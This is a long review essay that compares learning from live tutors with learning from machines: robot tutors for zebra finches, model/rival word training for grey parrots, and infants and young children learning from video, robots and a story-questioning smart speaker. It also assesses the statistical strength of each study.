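P = 0.62 is not evidence that the robot and the live tutors were equally good. Even if the two groups had had the same average score, the 95 percent confidence interval would have run from about 0.85 standard deviations in favour of the live tutors to 0.85 in favour of the robot. To show that two tutors are practically equivalent, researchers need to decide beforehand the largest difference that would be unimportant, then test enough birds to rule out anything larger. Araguas and colleagues describe the robot as potentially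 "as effective as a live tutor", which reasonably describes the average scores but is a stronger claim than the experiment can establish.

The same caution applies to the comparison with yoked birds. The researchers detected a difference in engagement partly because they analysed six sessions of each bird's behaviour. But each bird has only one adult song, so averaging many recordings of it cannot make up for having few birds.

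How researchers score songs adds more uncertainty. Both MANDABOT experiments used the program Sound Analysis Pro, which estimates how much of the tutor's song appears in the pupil's. In the RoboFinch experiment, Varkevisser found no significant correlation between this program's scores and those of human judges, although another program's scores agreed with the judges' fairly well. The disagreement may be partly because the judges looked at one motif from each bird while the programs compared ten. But if different measures rank the same birds differently, a small difference on one measure is weak evidence that one tutor is better.

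### Beyond the hour with the robot

In both experiments, the finches lived with both parents for their first 14 days and then with their mother until day 35. Their parents fed them and kept them warm, and MANDABOT took over only part of an adult male's role once the chicks could look after themselves. The experiments therefore provide no evidence about what would happen to a finch raised only by machines from hatching.

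The young males in both the robot and live-tutor groups also spent about 23 hours of each training day alone, and all day at weekends, with a mirror to reduce the effects of isolation. A live male that visits for an hour may teach less than one that shares the cage all day, so the comparison may have understated what live tutors can do. Isolation may also have held back both groups. *Female calls promote song learning in male juvenile zebra finches* reports that among males that pecked a key to hear a song, those living with an adult female reached a median similarity of 46 percent, compared with 28 percent for those living alone. Giving a robot's pupil a live companion might improve his song more than improving the robot would, though the companion could also distract him.

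Robots may be useful even if they teach no better than live birds, since a live tutor is not always available. Orfila (2025), in *A robot taught these birds a long-lost birdsong*, reports that scientists used a robot to teach a lost song to young chingolos, or rufous-collared sparrows, in South America. Chingolos might also be able to learn from a loudspeaker, as the closely related white-crowned sparrow can, so the robot may not have been necessary.

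The finch experiments measured the pupils' songs and their behavior with the robot, but did not test whether females liked the songs or whether the males could court a mate, deal with rivals and raise chicks. The young cowbirds showed that a good song score cannot replace these tests. The experiments ended when the robot-trained finches were 100 days old and the researchers moved them into aviaries with other zebra finches, where such tests would have been possible.

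## Why did grey parrots need live teachers to learn what words refer to?

A finch that copies its tutor's song accurately has learned the song, but a parrot that pronounces "paper" clearly may have learned only a sound. To use the word as a label, the parrot has to connect it with paper in general, including pieces it has never seen, and say it when asked what the object is. Pepperberg (2021), in *A Review of the Model/Rival (M/R) Technique for Training Interspecies Communication*, calls this connection reference. An animal that presses a green button to get food has linked the button with food but hasn't learned a symbol for green that also applies to grass.

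Grey parrots copy speech readily at home. *A survey of vocal mimicry in companion parrots* covered 187 greys, which averaged nearly 60 words each. Pet greys also use many phrases at suitable moments. *Social context influences the vocalizations of a home-raised African Grey parrot* describes a bird named Cosmo who was more likely to say phrases like "Where are you" when her owner was in another room.

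Few of the words pet grey parrots pick up seem to be labels. Roubalová, Jarůšková and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing the productive vocabularies of grey parrots (Psittacus erithacus) and young children*, matched pet greys with 21 Czech children who had vocabularies of similar size. The children used more names for objects, while the parrots used more greetings and conversational phrases. This may be because parrots are worse at connecting words with things, or because they have more use for greetings.

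### Food rewards, tapes and a human rival

In the 1940s and 1950s the psychologist O. H. Mowrer tried to teach birds to talk by rewarding them with food. Pepperberg (1994), in *Vocal Learning in Grey Parrots (Psittacus erithacus)*, lists a mynah, budgerigars, magpies, a yellow-headed parrot and a grey parrot among his pupils, and reports that they learned little or nothing. Later researchers shut mynahs and other talking birds in soundproof boxes and played them tapes of human voices, but that hardly worked either.

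Irene Pepperberg blames the use of food as a reward. If a hungry bird gets the same seed for saying "key" as for saying "cork", both words become ways of asking for seed, and nothing connects either word to its object. This explains why the birds didn't learn what the words meant, but not why they barely learned the sounds. The difficulty has persisted. *Failure of Operant Control of Vocal Learning in Budgerigars* (Seki, Osmanski and Dooling, 2018) reports that rewards also failed to control what budgerigars learned to say.

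In 1975 the German biologist Dietmar Todt had much more success by letting grey parrots watch two people talk. One person, the trainer, asked a question such as "What is your name?" and the other answered, "My name is Lora." Researchers call this model/rival training because the second person was both a model for the parrot to copy and a rival for the trainer's attention. The parrots learned far faster than any Mowrer had trained, though Pepperberg's accounts of their speed differ. *Cognitive and communicative capacities of Grey parrots* (Pepperberg, 2004) reports that they often learned an answer in less than a day, while the 2021 review says it took three to six days in most cases.

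But Todt's phrases didn't refer to anything the parrots could see or handle. Each parrot talked only to its own trainer and learned only the model's half of the conversation.

Pepperberg, who began working with a grey parrot named Alex in 1977, changed the method to teach what words meant. Her trainers used objects the bird already liked, and the reward for naming an object was the object itself, so saying "cork" earned a cork. One person asked the questions and another, the model, answered them. They regularly swapped roles, which showed the bird that anyone could ask or answer. The model sometimes made mistakes, and the trainer then scolded the model, took the object away and asked for another try. The bird also took turns, and at first it earned the object even for rough attempts.

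A bird that gets a cork for saying "cork" may still be asking for it rather than naming it. Pepperberg therefore taught Alex to begin requests with "I want". He could then correctly name an object that didn't interest him, throw it aside and ask for something better. He eventually learned labels for over 100 objects, seven colours, five shapes and quantities up to eight.

### Alex practises "five"

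A transcript from January 1981 covers about five minutes of work on Alex's pronunciation of "five". Pepperberg began as the trainer. She held up five wooden craft sticks and asked her colleague Bruce Rosen what they were. He answered "five wood", and she handed him the sticks. He started to break one apart, as Alex would have done.

Alex joined in with "'ii wood", leaving out the consonants. Rosen then took over as trainer. He replaced the broken stick, showed Alex the set, told him to say it better and asked how many there were, but Alex said "No!"

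Rosen turned away from Alex and asked Pepperberg, who was now the model, the same question. She gave Alex's faulty answer. Rosen asked her to do better too, and gave her the sticks when she said "five" clearly. She then turned to Alex and asked him how many sticks there were. He said "fife wood", which she accepted as close enough. She repeated "five" with a long "v", put one stick in his beak and left the others within his reach.

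In those few minutes Alex heard his own mistake, saw that it didn't earn the sticks and that a better version did. A tape of the same lesson would have contained the same words, but it couldn't have responded to the error he had just made or given him a stick.

### Taking the lesson apart

Alex's progress didn't show which parts of the lesson mattered. Pepperberg also worried that any change to his routine might put him off, so she used younger birds for most of the experiments that followed.

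The first two birds were Alo, aged 10 months, and Kyaaro, aged six and a half months. For about 11 months they had two sessions a day, five days a week, rotating between a live pair of trainers, videos and audiotapes. Each method covered two labels. The two birds were taught most labels by different methods, so Alo learned "cork" from people while Kyaaro saw it taught on video. The videos showed Alex being taught the same words, and the audiotapes were the soundtracks of those videos.

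Alo named each of her two live-taught objects correctly on 34 of 40 first tries. Kyaaro's words were too garbled to test until he had trained for another seven months, but he then scored 34 and 35 out of 40. Each bird scored 0 out of 80 on the four labels taught from recordings. When alone, both birds practised the words they had learned from people but not the ones from recordings.

Pepperberg and her students then tried versions that put back some of what the recordings lacked. They usually stopped after 50 sessions if a bird hadn't learned. Birds taught by live pairs generally began trying a new word within 20 to 25 sessions. In the same period, each bird learned other labels from a live pair.

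| Lesson | Birds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Audiotape, alone | Alo, Kyaaro | No labels learned |
| Video, alone | Alo, Kyaaro | No labels learned |
| Video, with the object as a possible reward | Alo, Kyaaro | No attempts, so no rewards |
| Video, with a person pointing at the screen | Alo, Kyaaro | A few attempts, no labels learned |
| Video, with a person who named the object and would hand it over | Kyaaro, Griffin | Some unclear attempts, no labels learned |
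| Live video feed, with the same kind of help | Griffin | More attempts at one word, no labels learned |
| Flicker-free LCD screen, with a person pointing | Griffin, Arthur | Almost no attempts, no labels learned |
| One live trainer with her back turned | Alo, Kyaaro | No labels learned |
| One live trainer sharing the object with the bird | Griffin | No attempts in 50 sessions, then very fast learning from a pair |
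| One live trainer and Alex | Griffin | Two labels learned, in about twice the usual number of sessions |

Parrots see flicker at roughly twice the rate that people do, so the older screens may have looked to them like a series of flashing stills. The LCD test removed the flicker, but that didn't help, at least when the person beside the bird only pointed and praised.

The test with a reward is weaker than it looks because, as Pepperberg concedes, the birds had no way of knowing that they could now earn the object. A student in another room listened through headphones and could lower the object on a pulley when the bird tried to say its name. Neither bird ever tried, but both had already sat through videos in which nothing they did had any effect. The live feed had a different problem, which was that Alex began saying "chalk", one of the words in the lesson, around Griffin. Griffin still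 failed the test.

Griffin's failure with a single trainer is the most informative. In *Vocal learning in the grey parrot (Psittacus erithacus)*, Pepperberg, Sandefer and colleagues (2000) had one person show him an object, name it, ask him about it and offer it as a reward if he tried the word. After 50 sessions, he hadn't said either of the words he was being taught. When a second person joined, he was using them after two or three sessions instead of the usual 20 or so. He had apparently already learned the words but hadn't known how to use them.

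It seems unlikely that the silent birds in front of screens had also learned something, because birds that moved from video to a live pair still needed about 20 sessions. The words weren't too hard either. *How cognitive processing and social interaction affect allospecific vocal learning* (Pepperberg, 1999) reports that a live pair later taught Kyaaro "cork", which he had failed to learn from video, and "wood", which he had failed to learn from tape. He scored 35 out of 40 on each.

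### Reference, use and social interaction

According to Pepperberg, a parrot needs three things from a lesson. It must be able to tell what the word refers to and see what the word is good for, which she calls functionality. It also needs social interaction, so that a teacher can direct its attention to the right thing and adjust the lesson to what it can already do.

Her evidence for reference comes from Alex, who learned to recite a string of sounds without learning what they meant. Two trainers taught him eight sounds adapted from Korean number words, without connecting them to quantities. He turned his back and preened until they added a sheet of paper with the numerals 1 to 8 on it. He normally learned a new word in days or weeks, but the string took him nine months. He could then recite it correctly in 16 of 20 tests. When the trainers showed him sets of fewer than eight objects, he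 usually recited the whole string, and he kept doing so after they had matched the eight sounds to eight objects.

The best evidence that functionality matters is Griffin's sudden progress once he saw two people use the words to get things. The evidence for interaction comes from the videos, which showed the objects and what people did with them, and from the trainer who turned her back. She talked about a key hanging within the bird's reach and praised any attempt to name it, but she and the bird never looked at it together.

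However, these experiments rarely removed only one part of the training at a time. Alex's number string lacked both reference and a clear use, and the trainers never showed him how to count a smaller set. The trainer who turned her back withheld the key as well as her attention. Griffin's sessions with a single trainer lacked both a rival and a demonstration, so he may have started talking because someone else was getting the objects. Pepperberg acknowledged in 1999 that several combinations remained untested, including full reference and functionality without social interaction.

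Exchanging roles seems to speed up learning but not to be necessary for it, because Griffin learned two labels from Alex and one person even though Alex never took the questioner's role. The 2021 review nevertheless describes each element as necessary, which its own results don't quite support.

Pepperberg regards using another species' sounds meaningfully as "exceptional" learning, which an animal would be unlikely to do in normal development, and argues that it needs unusually strong social input. She doesn't claim that all learning needs this much help, so recordings could still teach easier things. Kleinberger, Cunha and colleagues (2023), in *Birds of a Feather Video-Flock Together*, cite an experiment in which wild tits learned new behaviour by watching videos of other birds.

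### How far to trust five birds

All of these results come from five parrots in one research group, and most of the experiments used one or two of them. Alo's 68 correct answers out of 80 are good evidence about Alo, but they don't show how many other parrots would learn the same way. The design partly makes up for the small sample, because each bird served as its own comparison and birds learned from live teachers the same words they had failed to learn from recordings.

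The comparison also had a drawback, because a bird that gets a cork from people in the morning and nothing from a screen in the afternoon may learn to ignore the screen. A parrot with no live lessons might try harder to learn from video, though the early failures with tapes give little reason to expect success.

Alo and Kyaaro's preference for human teachers may partly reflect their upbringing. Breeders had raised them by hand, and in the laboratory people took the place of a flock. Starlings showed a similar pattern in a 1983 experiment with seven hand-raised birds. Those that lived closely with people copied human sounds, and none learned from tapes of speech.

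Sceptics of animal language research often suspect that trainers unknowingly give away the answers. Pepperberg guarded against this by having each label tested by a student who had never taught it. The student used new examples of the object and mixed in questions on other topics. Pepperberg sat where she could see neither the bird nor the object and repeated the word she heard. Cueing could still have raised some scores, but it can't easily explain why birds practised live-taught words in private and never recorded ones. Observers may also misinterpret what the birds say. The parrot researcher Péron notes that people readily attribute intentions to parrots because their speech sounds so human.

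The most serious challenge came when two European laboratories tried to repeat the training with ten grey parrots, using model/rival methods, and had little success. They then tried four methods with two of the birds. One bird learned three labels from a person who repeated a word and showed the object only when the bird said it. The bird used one of these labels referentially. He also learned one word through model/rival training but didn't use it referentially. The other bird learned nothing. LECC's *Study on referential communication*, a summary from the animal behaviour laboratory at Paris Nanterre, is more positive and reports that the laboratory's parrots could learn French labels referentially.

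So training by a live pair does not work reliably, and other methods can work too. Pepperberg attributes most failures in this field to the trainers, who must pay extreme attention to detail. She may be right, but her account is hard to test because any failure can be blamed on poor training. The evidence that a parrot needs some live partner is stronger. In the European trials, daily playback of recorded words again taught the birds nothing.

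### Screens that respond

None of these experiments tested a machine that could do much of a trainer's job. The pulley came closest, but a person operated it, and it could respond only after a bird had tried to speak. A better test would use a machine that named whatever the parrot picked up, corrected its attempts to say the name and handed over the object, with a yoked control for comparison.

Pepperberg's group at the MIT Media Lab started to build a system called "PollyGlot", in which picking up a tagged object would start a video about that object and dropping it would stop the video. The project ended before the system got beyond a prototype.

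More recent work has used screens mainly to give pet parrots company. In Kleinberger and colleagues' three-month study, 18 birds learned to start a video call by ringing a bell and touching a picture of another parrot, and they made 147 calls. Some owners reported that their birds had learned to forage, or even to fly, by watching others on the screen. But the study had no comparison group, and a young or newly stimulated bird might have learned these things anyway.

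A follow-up, the University of Glasgow's *Polly wants a chatter* (2024), compared live calls with recordings. Nine parrots started 65 of a possible 108 calls when a live bird was at the other end, and 40 when they got a recording. They also stayed engaged longer with live calls, averaging 266 seconds compared with 166. The researchers caution that the study was too small to establish whether the parrots knew the difference. It also measured interest rather than learning, and greater interest may not improve learning. Young finches, for example, were drawn to responsive robots but did not clearly copy their songs any better.

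Touchscreens might at least reduce the risk that an experimenter gives away the answer during a test. Partly for this reason, Barbay, Jaña Ubal and Sepulveda Álvarez built an app in which parakeets choose the largest of several amounts on a screen (*Measuring Discrimination Abilities of Monk Parakeets Between Discreet and Continuous Quantities*, 2022). A similar app could play a word and let a parrot choose the matching picture, to test whether the bird understood the word even if it never said it.

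## When do infants and toddlers learn from a machine?

Pepperberg thinks a grey parrot needs so much help learning to call a cork "cork" because parrots don't normally do this. Nearly all babies learn the sounds of speech, so it would be reasonable to expect them to manage with a less attentive teacher, or with a machine that plays speech clearly and often.

### Five hours of Mandarin

Young babies can tell apart the speech sounds of all the world's languages. Between 6 and 12 months, they become much worse at telling apart sounds that their own language doesn't use. In *Foreign-language experience in infancy*, Kuhl, Tsao and Liu (2003) tested whether a small amount of foreign speech could reverse this decline, and whether it mattered if the speech came from a person or a recording.

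The study began with 32 American nine-month-olds from homes where people spoke only English. Over four weeks, half of them had 12 sessions of 25 minutes each with four native Mandarin speakers, who took turns. In each session, a speaker read children's books for 10 minutes and played with toys for 15. The speaker used the babies' names, often made eye contact, and talked in the high-pitched, exaggerated way adults use with babies. The other half had the same kind of sessions in English.

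The test used two Mandarin consonants, written "q" and "x" in the usual romanisation, that English speakers find hard to distinguish. The researchers synthesised them to differ only in how quickly they got loud. One consonant played repeatedly, and when it changed to the other, a baby who turned towards a mechanical toy, such as a bear with a drum, saw the toy move. Each baby's score was the average of the percentage of changes on which the baby turned and the percentage of trials without a change on which the baby didn't. A baby who turned at random would score about 50 percent.

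Babies who had heard Mandarin averaged 65.7 percent, and those who had heard only English averaged 56.7 percent. The first group did about as well as babies in Taiwan who had heard Mandarin all their lives. The test took place 2 to 12 days after the last session, and babies tested later did no worse.

Kuhl and colleagues then gave another 32 babies the same lessons on professionally made DVDs, with the same four speakers filmed as if looking at the baby. Half of these babies saw and heard the speakers, and half only heard them. The recordings contained about 50,000 Mandarin syllables, compared with about 33,000 in the live sessions. Even so, neither group did better than the babies who had heard only English.

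Only 10 of the 16 babies in the live Mandarin group and 11 of the 16 in the live English group finished the sessions and the test, compared with 28 of the 32 who had recordings. The two live groups lost similar numbers, so the comparison between them is probably fair. The comparison with the recordings is less reliable, because the babies who finished the live sessions may have been unusually attentive or easy-going.

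On a five-point scale, observers rated the babies' attention at about 3.5 in the live sessions, 2.8 for video and 1.5 for sound alone. Greater attention in the live sessions could explain much of the difference in learning, although babies who watched video paid more attention than those who only heard the sound and learned no more. A live speaker also responds to the baby and looks at toys that are in the room. The experiment had no yoked control, so it can't separate these advantages.

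Babies can learn some speech patterns from loudspeakers. In earlier experiments, they did so when the recording contained only a few artificial syllables. Natural Mandarin is much harder to learn from. In the Mandarin study, the two test syllables made up only about 7 percent of what the babies heard and came from several voices.

### What social gating means

Kuhl proposed the social gating hypothesis to explain such results. According to *From behavioral synchrony to language and beyond*, she argued in 2007 that babies learn speech by tracking its statistical patterns, while a social partner guides their attention and arousal and gives them the right information at the right time. A partner could therefore help by making the baby more alert or the speech easier to interpret.

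There is some evidence for each. When the Mandarin speakers looked at a toy they were talking about, the babies tended to look at it too, which may have helped them pick out words. Neuroscience News' *Social Skills Linked to Second Language Learning in Infants* describes a later study with live Spanish tutors, in which babies who shifted their gaze more during the sessions had larger brain responses to Spanish sounds. This is a correlation, and more mature babies may simply be better at both.

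UConn Today's *Infants Are More Likely to Learn When With a Peer* (2018) reports on research by Kuhl, Sarah Roseberry Lytle and Adrian Garcia-Sierra, who found that babies learned language better from video when another baby was with them. They propose that a companion increases babies' arousal, or alertness, and that this helps them learn. The benefit is unlikely to come from better information, because another baby who doesn't know the language can't explain it.

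The finding also complicates the lesson of the Mandarin experiment, because it means babies can learn something about speech from a screen if they have company. Some babies in the live Mandarin sessions had company too, since they attended in groups of one to three. But company doesn't always help, since young starlings learned less from a loudspeaker when they lived with another starling.

Kuhl and colleagues compared their results with those from songbirds, and cited an experiment by Eales as evidence that a young zebra finch must see and interact with its tutor to learn. Later work with finches suggested that this requirement is less strict. The better parallel with infants may be the dopamine that a finch's brain releases when a live tutor sings, which acts much like a gate on learning. Experimenters can block this dopamine in finches but not in babies, so in humans the gate remains a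 metaphor for several processes that may not always occur together.

### Learning verbs over video chat

Toddlers usually learn less from a video than from the same lesson in person, a gap researchers call the "video deficit". In *Let's Chat*, Troseth, Strouse and colleagues (2018) point out that the deficit appears mainly when children have to transfer what they learned from the screen to the real world. For example, a child may look at the correct picture on a screen when a voice names it but be unable to pick out the real object.

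An earlier experiment suggested that toddlers have trouble learning from video because it lacks interaction. Two-year-olds followed a woman's directions for finding a hidden object about three times as often when she was in the room as when she spoke from a television. In a follow-up, the woman first spent five minutes with each child over a live video link. She chatted with the parent, played "Simon Says" and told the child to look under their own chair for a sticker. The two-year-olds then used her directions about as well as if she had been in the room.

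Roseberry, Hirsh-Pasek and Golinkoff (2014) tested the same idea with words. *Young Children Learning from Touch Screens* describes how they taught made-up verbs to children aged 24 to 30 months. A woman performed an action, such as turning a toy in an unusual way, and said "I'm meeping this toy." Some children met her in person, some talked to her over video chat, and some watched a recording of her video chat with another child. The recording was a yoked control because it showed everything the woman had said and done for the first child. She paused after asking a question, but then carried on regardless of how the second child responded.

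The researchers tested the children by showing them two video clips side by side, one with the "meeping" action and one with a different action, and asking which was meeping. The children who had met the woman in person or by video chat learned more than those who had watched the recording. Evidently, children could learn these verbs from a person on a screen, as long as that person could respond to them.

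The yoked recording removed good timing, but it also showed the woman talking to someone else, so her remarks would often have been wrong for the child watching. The experiment therefore can't separate the timing of her replies from their content. The test was also fairly easy in one respect, because all the children answered by looking or pointing at a screen. Those who had learned from video didn't have to apply the word to anything in the room.

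### When a responsive screen was not enough

Troseth and colleagues set a harder task. They taught 176 toddlers, aged about 24 or 30 months, that an unfamiliar object was a "modi". A woman put one of two objects in an opaque bucket and the other in a clear bin, then looked into the bucket and said "I see a modi!" The child could see only the object in the clear bin, so to learn the word, the child had to work out from her gaze that she meant the hidden one.

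The woman was either in the room or on a screen, and either responsive or unresponsive. When she was responsive, she used the child's name, made eye contact and paused if the child got distracted. When she was unresponsive, she smiled at set times and kept talking. Another researcher, who didn't know which object was the modi, then asked each child for it four times, using real objects. A child who guessed would be right twice on average.

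| Speaker | Average at 24 months, out of 4 | Average at 30 months, out of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| In the room, responsive | 2.64 | 3.09 |
| In the room, unresponsive | 1.95 | 2.95 |
| On screen, responsive | 2.23 | 2.55 |
| On screen, unresponsive | 2.18 | 2.00 |

The younger children did better than chance only with a responsive person in the room. The older ones also learned from an unresponsive person in the room, but neither age group reliably learned from the screen. Troseth and colleagues suggest that older toddlers have had more practice at learning from speech that isn't directed at them, for example in daycare.

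The clearest result is that the older children learned more from a person in the room than from a person on a screen. The paper also concludes that responsiveness on a screen was not sufficient for learning, but the data do not establish this. With 22 children in each group, the 95 percent confidence interval for the older children with the responsive screen runs from about 1.85 to 3.25, which includes both the result expected from guessing and the average of the children who had a responsive person in the room. Among the younger children, the differences between the four conditions were not statistically significant.

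Inattention doesn't explain this result, though it might explain the result of the Mandarin experiment. According to the paper's table of averages, the younger children watched the screen about 96 percent of the time and the live woman about 85 percent, although its text reports the opposite. Children who watched more didn't learn more in either age group.

Several differences could explain why video chat worked for Roseberry's verbs but not reliably for the modi. Children heard each verb 12 times but heard "modi" only four times, and those in the modi study also had to recognise the real object after seeing it on a screen. The children in Roseberry's study played with the woman before the lesson. The children in the modi study had no such introduction, and the researchers tested them before video chat was common in homes. Almost all of them watched television every week and may have learned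 that people on screens don't talk to them. In other experiments, babies reacted less to a person on a live video link if they had first seen an unresponsive recording. Pepperberg's parrots may have learned to ignore screens in the same way.

An adult beside the child can help. Troseth and colleagues cite two studies in which toddlers were more likely to learn words from video chat if they sat with an adult who responded to the person on the screen. In another study, which used recorded video, more children learned the word when a parent pointed out that the objects on television were the same as the ones in the room. Toddlers seem to benefit more from this kind of help than the parrots did, which gained little when a person sat with them and pointed at the screen.

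### Following a robot's gaze

A robot avoids some of the difficulties of a screen because it is in the room with the child and can turn towards a real object. The child then has to decide whether the robot's movement means anything, since adults don't follow the turn of a swivel chair the way they follow another person's gaze.

In *“Social” robots are psychological agents for infants*, Meltzoff, Brooks and colleagues (2010) tested whether 18-month-olds would follow a robot's gaze after watching it interact with someone else. The robot was a metallic humanoid 50 centimetres tall, with black rings around the cameras in its head. For less than two minutes, 16 babies watched it take turns with an adult. When she asked where its tummy was, it touched its torso, and when she raised her arm, it raised its own. A hidden operator triggered each movement. The adult then left, and the robot turned its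 head four times towards one of two objects at the sides of the room.

Thirteen of the 16 babies looked at the same object as the robot at least once. Seven of another 16 did so after seeing the robot make exactly the same movements while the adult sat still. For a third group of 16, the robot again made the same movements, but the adult performed her part in reverse order so the two no longer matched, and nine babies followed the robot's gaze. Only three did when the robot had stayed still while the adult talked to it.

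Meltzoff and colleagues conclude that the babies treated the sociable robot as something that could see. The robot had never responded to the babies, so they must have learned about it as bystanders. Young song sparrows also learn by overhearing others, and the parrot Griffin began to use new words after watching two people use them.

But the evidence that the interaction mattered, and not just the robot's movement, is weaker than it first appears. The replayed movements are the fairest comparison, and an exact test on the published counts gives P = 0.07 for 13 against 7 babies and P = 0.25 for 13 against 9. Much of the overall difference comes from the robot that stayed still, which also made no arm movements to attract attention during the test. The babies also didn't follow the sociable robot consistently. Their average score was 0.56 on a scale from −4 (always looking at the wrong object)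 to 4 (always looking at the right one).

Babies will follow some very simple machines. In a 1998 experiment by Johnson, Slaughter and Carey, 12- to 15-month-olds turned in the same direction as a fuzzy blob if it had something like a face or had beeped and flashed in response to their actions. Human gaze seems to influence babies more. *The understanding of congruent and incongruent referential gaze in 17-month-old infants*, a 2020 eye-tracking study, showed 32 babies videos of a person or a humanoid robot acting on an object while looking towards or away from it. The direction of the person's gaze affected how much the babies looked at the object more than the direction of the robot's gaze did.

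### Hearing a word from a robot

Following a speaker's gaze helps a child learn words because it shows which object the speaker is naming. By 18 months, babies can learn a new word this way even if they were looking at something else when they heard it. In experiments published in 2009, Laura O'Connell, Diane Poulin-Dubois and their colleagues tested whether babies can also learn words by following a robot's gaze. *Infants' understanding of the epistemic nature of eye gaze* (Demke-Pettigrew, 2008), a doctoral thesis by one of the team, describes the experiments.

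The robot was 46 centimetres tall and wore a red shirt. It could move its head, eyes and mouth, and it spoke with a human voice through a built-in loudspeaker. In the first experiment, 26 babies of about 18 months heard it say a made-up word, such as "dax", four times. The robot looked either at the toy the baby was already looking at or at a different one. A person then tested whether the baby knew which toy the word referred to.

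In one study, babies followed a robot's gaze to the right toy but didn't learn the word it was teaching. When a human speaker gave the same lesson, babies learned the word whether or not they were looking at the right toy at first. In a third experiment, the researchers made the robot interact contingently, and babies still didn't learn the word.

The most surprising failure was that babies didn't learn a new word from the robot even when both were already looking at the same toy. The baby heard the word while looking at a new object, and could have learned it by connecting the two, without interpreting the robot's gaze. The researchers infer that babies don't think a robot intends to refer to things. This fits another experiment in the thesis, in which 18-month-olds expected a person who had seen someone hide a toy to point to the right place, but didn't expect this of a robot.

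Other explanations are possible. The babies may have been too interested in the strange sight of a talking robot to learn a word. Or they may have connected the word with the toy but not expected a person to use the robot's word for it. A test in which the robot asked for the toy could have helped show whether the babies had failed to learn the word or had learned it but not carried it over to people.

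Babies can learn from some teachers that aren't human. The thesis describes an experiment by Meltzoff in which 18-month-olds watched a person try and fail to complete an action, then completed it themselves, though they had never seen it done. They didn't do this after watching a mechanical pincer make the same attempts. But in a later study by Johnson and colleagues, 15-month-olds completed actions after watching failed attempts by a stuffed orangutan that had a face and responded to people. A face and some responsiveness may be enough for a baby to infer a toy's goal, but not to learn a word from a robot.

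### Answering a baby's babbling

A machine can respond to babbling without gaze or words. Goldstein, King and West found that a mother's well-timed smiles were enough to change an 8-month-old's babbling. Much younger babies are also sensitive to timing. In 1987, Bloom and colleagues found that 3-month-olds' sounds became more like speech after an adult responded to them for six minutes than after an adult responded at random times.

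Good timing is the easiest part of a caregiver's response to build into a machine. The tablet app responded to babies' voices by drawing shapes within a fraction of a second, and a video of a female finch fluffing up her feathers at the right moments improved young males' songs. But the app experiment measured how much babies vocalised, not whether their sounds became more like speech. A mother's smile may also be more rewarding to a baby than a coloured shape.

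An artificial face that smiled in response to the baby would be a closer test, but the faces in screen experiments almost never adjust to what the baby does, according to *The Role of Talking Faces in Infant Language Learning*, a 2023 review. Most of what is known about how babies learn speech from faces on screens therefore comes from faces that did not respond to them.

### Timing, content and shared attention

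Contingency has helped with different things at different ages, and the machines in these experiments have reproduced only some of its parts.

| Age | What children learned | Helpful partner | Less helpful or unhelpful partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 8 months | More speech-like babbling | An adult who responded just after the baby's sounds | An adult who responded at other times |
| 9 to 10 months | Foreign speech sounds | A live speaker with books and toys | The same speakers on video or audio |
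| 18 months | Names of objects | A person who looked at the object | A robot that looked at the object, responsive or not |
| 24 to 30 months | Verbs, tested on a screen | A person who responded, live or by video chat | A recording of her chat with another child |
| 24 to 30 months | Name of a hidden object, tested with real objects | A responsive person in the room | The same person on a screen, responsive or not |

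Timing alone affected only babbling. To learn a word, a child also has to connect it with the right object or action, and a well-timed smile can't help with that.

Timing still matters when children learn words. Reed, Hirsh-Pasek and Golinkoff had parents teach their toddlers new action words and interrupted some of the lessons by calling the parent's mobile phone. The toddlers learned the words only when the lesson was uninterrupted. A parent who stops to answer a call can therefore lose part of the advantage that a live teacher has over a recording.

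Shared attention seems to matter most for learning the names of things, but the robot experiments show that it isn't enough by itself. At 18 months, babies looked where the robot looked but didn't learn the word it taught. At 24 months, toddlers needed a responsive person in the room to learn which hidden object was the modi, but by 30 months they could learn from a person in the room who paid no attention to them. This could mean that children depend less on a teacher's responsiveness as they get older, though the comparison rests on a single word and one small group of children at each age.

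None of these experiments used conversational AI. The screens showed real people, and the robots followed scripts or an operator's commands. The results therefore don't establish whether a toddler would learn words from software that composes its own replies. Unlike the yoked recording, such software can give timely answers that fit what the child has said. But a toy without a camera can't detect that a child who asks "what's that?" is holding a spoon, and children under three often need a word for something they can point to but can't yet describe.

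## Do older children learn as much from robots and conversational AI as from people?

By about age three, children can follow a story and answer questions about it, so software that only hears and speaks can do more of a teacher's work than it could with a toddler. Most experiments with children this age have tested such software on short, well-defined lessons, such as a picture book, a science cartoon or a list of foreign words.

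In dialogic reading, an adult reading to a child stops to ask questions and responds to the answers. This usually helps children's language more than plain reading does, but many parents lack the time for it or assume that listening is enough. A machine that asks good questions might be most useful in homes where nobody reads with children this way.

### A smart speaker that asks about the story

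Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Same benefits, different communication patterns*, tested a smart speaker as a reading partner for 90 American children aged three to six. Each child looked through the picture book *Three Bears in a Boat*. A Google Home Mini read the story aloud to 33 children and asked nine questions along the way. An adult experimenter read it to 31 others and asked the same questions, and read it to the remaining 26 without asking any.

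Six of the questions had answers in the text, such as "What did the bears break?" The other three were harder and required the child to infer or summarise something, such as how the bears searched for a new shell. The speaker and the adult followed the same script, which the researchers had written in advance. To write it, the researchers tried the questions on 20 children, sorted their answers into types and wrote a response for each type. Many of these children described the coming weather as scary rather than stormy, so the researchers added "scary" to the answers the speaker would accept.

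A later report, apparently on the same experiment, includes a fourth group of 27 children, who heard the speaker read the story without asking questions. Right after the reading, every child took a comprehension test with new questions.

| Reader | Asked questions? | Children | Average score out of 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | No | 26 | 9.9 |
| Adult | Yes | 31 | 11.2 |
| Smart speaker | No | 27 | 8.7 |
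| Smart speaker | Yes | 33 | 11.6 |

The questions raised children's comprehension by about half a standard deviation, after adjustment for age, vocabulary and experience with such devices. The benefit did not clearly depend on who asked them. Children understood least when the speaker only read aloud, as an audiobook would.

The 2021 analysis compared three of these groups. Children who discussed the story with the adult scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than those who only listened to an adult, and children who discussed it with the speaker scored 0.44 higher. The difference of 0.20 between the two was not statistically significant (P = 0.29). But the 95 percent confidence interval implied by that P value runs from about 0.57 in the adult's favour to 0.17 in the speaker's, so, as with the robot finches, the experiment did not establish that children learned equally well from both.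 In the later analysis the difference was close to zero, but the speaker's advantage over an adult who only read was not quite statistically significant (P = 0.06).

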